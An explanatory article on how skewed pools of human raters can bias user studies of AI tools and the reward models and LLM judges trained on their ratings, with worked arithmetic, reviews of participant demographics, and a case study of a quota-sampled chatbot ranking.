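# Demographic sampling bias in user studies of AI tools and in the automated judges built on them

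## How a skewed group of raters can shape an automated judge

Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators produce work that has no answer key, so developers ask people to rate it. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers also build automated judges, which are models that score or compare AI outputs in place of a person. They use these judges to rank competing systems and to train new ones. The developers of most judges took the ratings of a group of people as the standard of quality.

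The raters behind an automated judge may differ greatly from the public. They may be students, one company's engineers, or regulars on a crowdwork site. Demographic sampling bias is the error that results when groups' shares among the raters differ from their shares in the wider population and the groups also respond differently. A skewed set of raters is therefore not enough to produce a wrong answer. A judge can also favour some groups for reasons other than who its raters were, so finding both skewed raters and a judge that favours some groups does not prove that one caused the other. Evidence of that causal link is much harder to get than evidence of either finding.

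### From using a tool to training a judge

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) give an early and detailed account of the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At the AI company Anthropic, they hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to chat with a language model about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation went on from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They dropped the comparisons in which a worker had only the faintest preference, counted the rest equally, and trained a model on the pooled choices to predict which reply a worker would prefer.

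A reward model is an automated judge trained on ratings or comparisons to output a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a scheme in which ordinary users compare answers from two versions of a model side by side, and their choices become training labels. The scheme also estimates how attentive each user is, assuming that attentive users will favour the stronger model more often. This seems a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it might also classify users with consistent but unusual tastes as inattentive. Filtering out their choices would then add another skew.

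A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed in its prompt to rate or compare outputs, without being trained for the task. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes formats that include numerical scores, yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two outputs. Some developers use demographic prompting, which means telling the judge to rate as a member of a named group would. The judge's default profile is the group whose ratings it matches best without any such instruction. Human ratings still matter because developers compare a prompted judge's verdicts with people's before they rely on it.

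The participant pool is the people who take part in a study or supply the ratings. Pools drawn mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are called WEIRD. The target population is the group the researchers want to learn about from the study or the judge, and to name it they must decide what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for a system's designers, raters who supply evidence the designers lack, and raters who have some authority over the outcome. A pool that resembles the designers is not a problem if raters only stand in for them, but representation becomes a matter of fairness if raters have authority. The same paper separates a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which roughly matches the make-up of the population. Twenty people from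 each of twenty countries would be diverse without being representative of the world.

### The arithmetic

Suppose raters choose between two answers, X and Y, and let a group's mean be the percentage of its choices that go to X. Then, summing over groups:

pooled preference = Σ (pool share × group mean)

The target population's preference has the same form, with population shares in place of pool shares. Subtracting it leaves the error:

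sampling bias = Σ (pool share − population share) × group mean

The sampling bias in the average rating is zero when every group's share of the pool equals its share of the population. It is also zero when all the groups have the same mean, because the differences in share add up to zero. For example, a study whose raters are nearly all men can still give the right answer to a question on which men and women agree.

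Suppose group A prefers X 70% of the time and group B prefers it 30% of the time. In a pool that is 80% A, X wins 62% of the votes (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). In a population that is 35% A, X would win 44%. The bias is 18 points, enough to change the winner. With only two groups, the bias equals the difference in A's share between the pool and the population (0.45) times the difference between the groups' preference rates (40 points). A much milder skew would also change the winner. If A made up 55% of the pool and 45% of the population, X would win 52% of the votes in the pool but 48% in the population.

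Recruiting more people in the same way does not remove the bias. With 10,000 raters, the usual 95% margin around that 62% is about one point either way, so the study would report the wrong winner with great confidence. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents a case from outside AI. A survey of Facebook users drew about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points. In March, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted Facebook sample but 39% of American adults. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In a Census Bureau survey that month, 39% of them had received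 a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate education. The researchers calculate that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have estimated April vaccination as accurately as the 250,000 responses did.

Unequal shares did not explain all of that error, and this is where the simple formula runs out. It takes for granted that the members of a group who joined the pool answer like the members who did not. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, gives three conditions for avoiding selection bias. Researchers must have measured whatever affects both joining and answering, no kind of person with distinct answers may be missing altogether, and the mix in the sample must match the mix in the population. The formula covers only the mix. If the women in a chat community of image-making enthusiasts have different tastes from other women, a second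 error remains:

Σ pool share × (mean among members who joined − mean in the whole group)

Post-stratification reweights groups' answers so that each group counts by its share of the target population. It cannot remove this second error, and it cannot help with a group that has no raters. A large sample does help with thinly represented groups. Mercer cites a 2012 election poll of Xbox users in which only 1% were 65 or older, but that was still about 3,400 people.

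### When a few people do most of the rating

The shares in the formula are shares of ratings rather than raters. If a pool has equal numbers of people from A and B, but each member of A submits four times as many ratings as each member of B, A's share is 80%.

Workloads are often very uneven. Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at one stage about 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. For *WebGPT*, a system that answers questions by searching the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, and the top five provided around half of the data. Dividing 1 by the sum of everyone's squared shares of the data gives the number of equal contributors that would produce the same concentration. For WebGPT, that number is at most about 18. Outsiders usually cannot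 calculate it because, as Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) found in their review of the field, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, most papers neither documented their workforce nor discussed sample biases. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is more evenly spread. It has 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249.

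Concentration, where a few people supply most of the ratings, is a different problem from demographic skew. The Facebook survey was badly skewed, but no small group dominated it. Twenty prolific raters could match a population's mix of age and sex and still pass their individual habits on to the judge. Spreading the work over more people of the same kind reduces concentration but doesn't change the skew.

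### What a single score does to a split vote

Most reward models keep no record of who voted for what. They give each answer one score, usually by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap moves it towards 0 or 100%. In training, developers adjust the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With only X and Y to score, the best gap makes the predicted probability equal the observed share of votes. For the 80% A pool, that gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49 log-odds.

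| Group A's share of ratings | Votes for X | Fitted lead of X (log-odds) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 | X |
| 80% (the pool) | 62% | +0.49 | X |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | tie |
| 35% (the target population) | 44% | −0.24 | Y |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | Y |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains the standard interpretation of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the randomness comes from sampling an annotator at random from the population. Fitting the model doesn't test whether the annotators were sampled that way. If 62 of 100 votes favor one answer over another, the fitted scores differ by 0.49 whether the votes came from a random sample or from one chat room.

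The model's behaviour is less obvious for real prompts, which have many possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training combines hidden differences between annotators by Borda count, a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores. In that case, an answer's rank depends on how often, on average, people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. That average is still a weighted sum over groups, so the bias formula still applies, and a group that supplies 80% of the ratings on every pair has 80% of the weight in every answer's average.

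A lead of 0.49 still shows that the raters were split. A judge that always names the higher-scoring answer loses that information, turning the raters' 62% preference for X into 100%. Amplification occurs when the judge, or the way people use it, makes a preference more one-sided than it was among the raters. Here, the judge amplifies a preference for X even though 56% of choices in the target population would have gone to Y.

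Amplification can also happen before the judge exists. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the votes on an item to a majority label before training, which removes the split from the reward model's training data. Amplification can also happen later, during RLHF. In the mathematically ideal solution, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the two answers start with even chances and X's score is 0.49 higher, X's probability rises to 62% at β = 1, 92% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10.

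A chatbot's output after training also depends on its output before training. If a chatbot already gives X 99% of the time, training it at β = 1 against a reward model fitted to the target population, which leans towards Y, lowers that share only to 98.7%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, which they observed in experiments with two small language models. One-sided output is therefore poor evidence that the pool of raters was skewed.

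### Three routes to the same leaning

Nakano and colleagues looked at 64 answers that a version of WebGPT, a question-answering model, gave to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers listed the model's earlier training data, the search results, the contractors and the research team itself as possible influences, but did not separate their effects. It is also hard to tell why an automated judge favours a group, because this can happen in at least three ways.

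Training on ratings is the route in the worked example, where group A cast most of the votes and the votes set the scores.

A skewed pool can also affect which judge a developer selects, and this is easier to overlook. For example, a developer might compare two prompted judges, neither trained on ratings from the pool. On items like the one above, the first judge always picks X and the second always picks Y. The first agrees with 62% of the pool's votes and the second with 38%, so the developer keeps the first. With votes from the target population, agreement would have been 44% and 56%, and the developer would have kept the second.

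*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much the choice of human raters matters in practice, using a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three prompted judges all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in either order of presentation. On all pairs the gaps were smaller, and two of the three were compatible with zero. Experts and crowdworkers also differ in skill and recruitment, so these results don't measure demographic bias, but they do show that a claim that a judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Jha suspects that the judges' own training data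 came mostly from crowdworkers, but could not test this without knowing the data's source.

Checking a judge against the people whose ratings trained it is even worse, because copying their habits then counts as accuracy. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-comprehension datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. When they tested models on examples by workers absent from the training data, accuracy on one dataset fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. Results on the other two were mixed. They recommended keeping training and test annotators separate. The workers wrote questions instead of rating answers, so the drop may differ in size for judges, but that advice seems sound for judges too.

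The last source of skew is the base model, the existing language model from which developers usually build a reward model. It has already learned from vast amounts of text, and the reward model can inherit its leanings whoever does the rating. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model then scored single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. With one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even that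 did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

### What would show inheritance

A judge's leaning is inherited if it comes from who supplied the ratings, rather than from the base model or the training items. To test this, researchers can vary only the raters by having two groups rate the same items in the same format. They then train one judge on each group's ratings, with the same base model, settings and number of ratings, and compare the judges on new items. In the worked example, A's judge would put X ahead by 0.85 and B's judge would put Y ahead by the same amount. Training more judges on mixtures of the two groups' ratings would strengthen the evidence, since the lead should shift with each group's share, as it does in the table. To test selection, researchers can keep the candidate judges fixed, change the people who check them, and see whether a different judge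 wins.

Ordinary user data doesn't hold the items fixed, because people who chat with a tool choose their own prompts, as the workers did for Bai and colleagues. If one group asks about code and another about essays, judges trained on each group's choices will differ even if the two groups have identical tastes.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because two judges trained on different ratings will never match exactly. Bai and colleagues split one dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. When they trained a chatbot against one of the reward models, the two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used for training was giving higher scores than the other. A difference between two groups' judges counts as inheritance only if it is larger than the difference between judges trained on random halves of the same pool.

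Most published studies don't test how changing the raters affects a judge built on the same base model. Audits such as *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) can show that reward models match some groups' opinions better than others', but they don't vary the raters. Christian and colleagues kept the ratings fixed and changed the base model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, training models on one social group's ratings at a time with the same items and base models. They found differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, but these models write answers rather than judge them.

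## Who takes part in user studies of AI tools

The most careful counts of who takes part in studies of new technology come from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Several teams have reviewed years of conference papers and recorded who the participants were. Their counts predate most language-model tools, but researchers still recruit participants in similar ways.

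### Counting the participants

Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, examined all 3,269 papers from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of CHI, the leading conference in human-computer interaction. One researcher recorded where the participants lived, and a second independently coded 5% of the papers, with near-perfect agreement. Of the papers, 2,768 reported a study of people, but only 1,076 named the participants' country or gave enough detail to infer it. Those 1,076 papers contained 1,507 samples, since one paper can recruit in several countries. Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population, supplied 1,102 of the samples (73%). The researchers found no samples from 102 of the world's 195 countries.

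The 73% is a share of samples, not of papers or people. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) blurs this distinction by restating the figure as a share of papers in one place and giving the Western share of samples as 7.1% in another. The original paper also uses the wrong denominator when it reports that American samples made up 45.82% of the total. It divides 493 American samples by 1,076 papers, whereas dividing by the 1,507 samples gives about 33%. American samples were larger than average, so 55% of the participants whose country was known lived in the United States.

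These figures all exclude the 61% of human-subject papers that give no usable information about country. Linxen and colleagues call their 73% a conservative estimate and note that authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States. If so, the true Western share is higher by an unknown amount.

Convenience seems to explain much of the pattern. In 81% of the papers, the participants came from the same country as at least one author's institution. The non-Western share of samples did rise, from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020. About a quarter of the human-subject papers described education in enough detail to compare, and in those about 70% of participants were at university or had finished a degree.

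The bias toward Western participants did not ease everywhere. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama, 2023) applied a similar method to 715 papers from 2017 to 2021. Western countries supplied 79% of the samples, and the non-Western share fell from 25% to 21%. Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 papers from FAccT, the main conference on fairness in AI, and found that 84% drew only on people in Western countries and 63% only on Americans. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they count papers and many FAccT papers reanalyse standard datasets instead of recruiting participants. Thirteen of the papers used the same German credit data on 1,000 people.

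A participant's country does not show whether that person would ever use the tool. *Who is in the sample?* (Salminen et al., 2022) reviewed 725 user studies published from 2013 to 2021. In 422 of them, researchers tested something meant for a particular group, such as nurses or hikers. In 178 of those 422 (42%), the participants were surrogates, meaning people from outside the intended group. The surrogates were students in 124 studies and crowdworkers in another 42. Students stood in for the intended users in 69.7% of the surrogate studies and 29% of the 422 targeted studies.

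The other 303 studies tested general-purpose technology, and the reviewers counted anyone as a real user of it. They would have counted 20 students from one department as real users of a search engine. The review therefore can't show how skewed the participant pools were for general-purpose tools, which would include most chatbots.

### Three recent pools

All four reviews end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. More recent studies of language-model tools still recruit in much the same ways.

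Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) recruited 85 students for *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* through personal networks and advertisements at their own institutions. The students were 19 to 27 years old and attended universities in six European countries. Most were undergraduates, and there were almost equal numbers of women and men. The researchers compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions that made students do more of the thinking. On a logic puzzle, students who got hints instead of answers understood the solution better than those with the ordinary chatbot, by 1.14 standard deviations.

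The tool was meant for students of this generation, so the participants were real users by the standard of Salminen et al. But the paper also presents its findings as a "blueprint" for AI tools in fast-paced professional work. For that purpose, the same 85 people, all aged 27 or younger, are surrogates.

For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the crowdwork site that Bai and colleagues had used. Each worker chatted with one of six language models, and then another model interviewed the worker about the experience. The researchers accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 99% approval rate, which favours people who do this sort of work regularly. Of those who answered the demographic questions, 58% were men, 88% were White and 87% had at least a bachelor's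 degree. Only 8% gave a high school diploma as their highest qualification, while 39% of American adults in the vaccine survey comparison had no education beyond high school. Fewer than 5% were 60 or older. Liu and colleagues warn that readers might mistake this population's opinions for everyone's.

Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 participants for *Just-In-Time Objectives* through university mailing lists and social media. In hour-long sessions, the participants worked on their own writing, such as a research proposal or a short story, using a system that guesses a user's goal from their screen and tailors its help to that goal.

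### Who uses the tools

Whether these pools are skewed depends on the target population, and the gender make-up of one possible target, all chatbot users, has changed quickly. OpenAI infers the gender of ChatGPT's users from their first names, leaving out names that its method can't classify. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, about 80% of users had typically masculine names in late 2022 and early 2023, but by June 2025 52% had typically feminine names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names made up over half of the total in the first quarter of 2026, and that their share was still growing.

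ChatGPT users are also young. Quartz reported that, in the data to June 2025, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who had given their age. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that users aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India, one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and that a gender gap remains there. Use has been growing faster in poorer countries than in rich ones.

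A pool of Europeans in their early twenties is therefore closer in age to ChatGPT's busiest users than it might seem. The comparison is rough, though, because it uses shares of messages rather than shares of users. If young people send more messages each, they make up a smaller share of users than of messages. The 2026 figures also cover only consumer plans, not OpenAI's coding tool or its products for businesses and schools, so they are a poor guide to programmers, whose feedback trains some of the judges discussed later.

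Among the Mechanical Turk workers who identified as male or female, 61% were men, compared with about 48% of ChatGPT's users in mid-2025. If men and women differed by 10 percentage points in how often they prefer some answer, then by the bias formula this 13-point difference in shares would shift the result by only 1.3 points. Country is potentially a much bigger problem, because the pool included no one outside the United States. If people outside the country made up 80% of the target population and differed from Americans by the same 10 points, the result would be off by 8 points. Post-stratification could correct only the gender error, because the pool has no foreign raters to reweight.

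Changes in who uses AI tools also matter for automated judges, which can stay in use for years after people supplied the ratings. A pool of raters that matched ChatGPT's users in early 2023 would have been about 80% men. By mid-2025 about 48% of users were men, but a judge trained on the earlier ratings would still reflect the older pool.

### When a narrow pool limits a conclusion

Linxen and colleagues see value in studies with Western samples, such as American undergraduates. They object only when authors present findings that may not generalise as if they did. Whether a finding is likely to generalise depends on the kind of claim.

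The median study in the review by Salminen et al. had 23 participants. If a button's label is so confusing that 20% of users miss the button, the chance that at least one of 23 randomly chosen people misses it is 1 − 0.8²³, or more than 99%. The designers can then fix the label without knowing whether it would have confused 10% of users or 30%. But a sample of 23 is of little use for estimating how many users prefer the new design. If about half of them do, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, even before accounting for any skew in the sample.

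Studying a narrow group, such as students, is often good enough for finding faults in a tool, because a fault that causes problems for them will probably cause problems for some other people too. It is much less useful for showing that the tool has no faults. *What We've Learnt From Diversifying Study Participants* (Sarkar, 2024) describes four studies of software prototypes that needed a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers had assumed that everyone would have one, but many participants in African countries joined from phones or tablets. A study of American office workers, however large, would probably not have revealed that problem.

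Comparisons between two designs fall in between. If every group prefers the same design, any mix of groups will pick the right winner, although the margin will vary. Lam and colleagues collected some evidence on this by running a similar comparison with two sets of people. Fourteen of their 17 participants, and then 205 people from the crowdwork site Prolific, submitted screenshots of their own work. They chose between suggestions from the tailored system and suggestions from an ordinary language model that was not given the inferred goal. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons the tailored system won.

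| Type of suggestion | 14 people from the university recruitment | 205 people from Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Designs for new tools | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Feedback on the work | 71.4% | 66.1% |

The tailored system won with both groups, so the first pool gave the right direction, but its margins were larger on all three counts. With only 14 people, the gaps between the pools on tool designs and feedback could easily be chance, while the 15-point gap on expertise is harder to dismiss. Even that gap doesn't measure differences in taste alone, because the people on Prolific first confirmed or corrected the system's guess about their goal, and their tasks were more varied. Lam and colleagues also noticed that people who were just starting a piece of work often preferred the ordinary model's simpler tool designs. A pool with more people at that stage might therefore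 have produced a different margin, even with the same mix of ages and nationalities.

### Sixteen developers and the ones who stayed away

A tool's effect on productivity is also an average, and the traits that change it need not be demographic. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers took 19% longer when it was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

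Random assignment makes this a fair comparison for these developers on these tasks, but they were not typical developers. They knew their code extremely well, so an assistant was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer, and METR cautioned against applying the slowdown to developers in general. Reweighting the 16 by age or sex would not have corrected for this, because familiarity with the code probably mattered more. The study also used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved enormously since.

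The developers' mistaken belief that they had worked faster probably generalises better than the slowdown does. The slowdown is an average, which depends more on who was sampled, whereas the mistaken belief shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool helped them. This is a reason for caution about any judge trained on users' reports of how useful an answer was.

METR had trouble recruiting for a larger trial that it started later in 2025, as it explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay, which may have put others off. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about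 4% less, but the margins of error on both estimates included zero. METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger, since the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most were the most likely to be missing.

The simple formula leaves out this error. Developers' reliance on AI affected both whether they took part and the result, so even a pool with exactly the right ages, sexes and countries would have given the wrong answer.

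### Three AI tutor trials

A difference between two studies may not be due to who took part in them, as three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 show. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced only small gains, similar to those without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) reports that at a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

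African pupils did better with AI tutors, while American ones saw no benefit or even did worse, but other differences between the trials could account for this gap. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas the pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. The university trial had older students and a different tool, and it measured final grades, which can reflect much more than a mathematics test does. To isolate the effect of who the students were, researchers would have to give different groups the same tutor, support and test, much as a test of inheritance has different groups rate the same items.

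Differences within a single trial are better evidence than differences between trials, because more of the setting stays the same. In the Sierra Leone trial, the stronger students gained most, so the average gain would probably have been different in a school with a different mix of abilities, even in the same country.

### Small samples and wider recruitment

Researchers with small or convenience samples often say they are exploring an idea rather than measuring a population, which is a good defence of many studies. Salminen et al. accept that surrogate users can suit pilot and exploratory work. They suggest that a team that needs 200 participants but can't find enough real users could run the main study with surrogates and repeat it with about 30 real users as a check.

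However, the defence applies only to exploratory claims. Lam and colleagues write that their hour-long sessions were "not intended or powered for statistical comparisons", yet they report in their abstract that participants rated the new system's tools significantly higher than an ordinary chatbot. The defence also fails if someone later reuses the ratings to train or check a judge, because 17 people's preferences then become the standard for everybody.

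Larger projects can set quotas, as was done for age, ethnicity and politics in the chatbot ranking in the next section. Sarkar doubts that small studies can achieve anything similar. People differ in so many overlapping ways that a handful of participants from each of several countries can't represent those countries. Adding countries may still be worthwhile because it exposes researchers to circumstances and tasks they would not have thought of. Sarkar's participants included people analysing job preparedness in Nigeria and workplace discrimination in Kenya.

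Country can also be a misleading measure of a sample's diversity. Sarkar found that affluent participants from non-WEIRD countries had much in common with affluent participants from WEIRD ones. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to dividing people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD at all, because the world's people do not fall neatly into two groups. A pool of well-paid professionals from ten countries might be diverse in nationality but still narrow in income and education.

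Sarkar's group worked with partner organisations to recruit beyond the usual countries. People from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, Japan and Armenia made up between 21% and 53% of the participants in each of the four studies. The sessions took place by video call. Participants in the African countries often had slow connections and unreliable electricity, so the researchers turned off the video, saved progress continuously and recruited extra people to replace sessions that were cut short. They also adapted some protocols to work on phones or made separate mobile versions. Automatic transcription worked poorly for accents other than British and American ones, which is a problem for any study that analyses what people say aloud.

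Researchers can lose this diversity when they clean the data. Many routinely discard incomplete sessions, and Sarkar points out that this excludes people whose power or connection failed. Liu and colleagues dropped 39% of the sessions they had collected, either because they were incomplete or because a language model judged them to be of low quality. Such a filter preserves the mix of participants only if it removes sessions at the same rate in every group.

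## A chatbot ranking from 23,404 people sampled by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models based on comparisons by 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers set quotas by age, ethnicity and politics, instead of taking whoever was easy to reach, so they could measure how far the ranking depends on who votes. All three work at Prolific, the crowdwork site that supplied the participants.

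### Collecting the votes

The researchers recruited from 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them and could take part once for each. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

The figure of 23,404 may count sessions, so the number of different people may be lower. Participants could return, yet *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, which is barely more than one comparison per participant. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 21,352 participants, the same as the number of completed sets of ratings in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's own account of the project.

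In each session, the participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots at once. The participant had to complete at least three turns before rating the chatbots, and the median conversation had six. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the chatbot adapted, trust and safety, and overall preference. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, monitored the messages and warned people who made little effort. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

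Twenty-eight chatbots make 378 possible pairs, and researchers learn very little from the many that are mismatched. Petrova and colleagues chose pairs with a version of TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. It favours matches with the least predictable results. They ran a separate tournament in each stratum, so a chatbot that did well with one group would soon have faced tougher opponents there. Raw win rates are therefore not comparable between groups, and the researchers needed a statistical model to put the chatbots on a common scale.

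### From votes to scores

Their statistical model adds ties and group differences to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each chatbot has a baseline skill, θ, on each of the five questions. It also has a small bonus or penalty for each age band, ethnic group and political group. For a particular rater, chatbot i's lead over chatbot j is

η = (θ of i − θ of j) + (1/√3) × (i's adjustments for the rater's groups − j's adjustments)

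The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The lead then gives the probability of each result:

P(i wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(j wins) = e^−η / Z,  where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

A larger ν means more ties. Two equally good chatbots tie 10% of the time when ν is 0.22 and 65% of the time when ν is 3.7.

Suppose chatbot P has a baseline lead of 0.1 over chatbot Q, and age is the only trait that matters. The age adjustments favour P by 0.3 among the youngest raters and Q by 0.3 among the oldest. Then η is 0.27 for a young rater and −0.07 for an old one. If ν is 0.22, the young rater picks P 57% of the time and Q 33%, while the old rater picks P 42% of the time and Q 48%.

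The formula adds the adjustments together, so it assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates. Among Americans, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates, and the separate effects of the two traits explained the rest. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50%. Some of that could be chance, as there were only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. The check also covers only how often people call a tie, not which chatbot they prefer.

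Small samples produce apparent group differences by chance, so the researchers used partial pooling, which shrinks the adjustments for each group towards zero. For each trait, they estimated τ, the spread of the adjustments across groups. If age groups differ strongly and consistently, τ for age is large and the age adjustments shrink little. In a simplified version of the method, each apparent adjustment is multiplied by τ² / (τ² + s²), where s is its standard error. An apparent adjustment of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15 shrinks to 0.24 if τ is 0.30, but to 0.09 if τ is 0.10. Before seeing the data, the researchers assumed an average τ of about 0.08, so only fairly strong evidence would produce a large estimated difference between groups.

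In the final step, the researchers averaged each chatbot's adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census, and added the result to the chatbot's baseline skill. They then calculated how many points the chatbot would earn if it were compared once with every other chatbot, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

### What weighting can and can't repair

The census step is a form of post-stratification, which the two-group example from the opening section illustrates. Group A supplied 80% of the ratings but makes up 35% of the population. Each rating's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the ratings, so A's weight is 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.4375 and B's is 0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25.

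| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Votes for X | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| Weight per rating | 0.4375 | 3.25 | |
| Weighted votes for X | 245 | 195 | 440 |

The estimate falls from 62% to 44%, which is the population's true preference. The cost is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted raters that would carry the same information is

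(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,265.6 ≈ 441

Weighting widens the 95% margin of error from about 3 points to about 4.6. That is worth accepting to remove an 18-point bias, but if A and B had agreed, weighting would have reduced precision without removing any bias.

Recruiting 350 people from A and 650 from B would have avoided the loss of precision, since every weight would be 1. Petrova and colleagues instead recruited similar numbers in every stratum. This gives much better estimates for small groups, but makes the national average less precise than it would be with the same number of raters recruited in census proportions.

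HUMAINE has ratings from only two countries, so no weighting could make it represent the world. The researchers also didn't stratify by gender or education, and the census weights don't correct for either.

Weighting can also magnify the error from participants who differ from the rest of their group. Suppose the members of B who joined pick X 40% of the time, but B as a whole picks it 30% of the time. In the unweighted pool, this 10-point error would move the result by 2 points, because B supplies a fifth of the ratings. After weighting, B counts for 65% of the result, so the same error raises the estimate by 6.5 points to 50.5%, and X wrongly wins.

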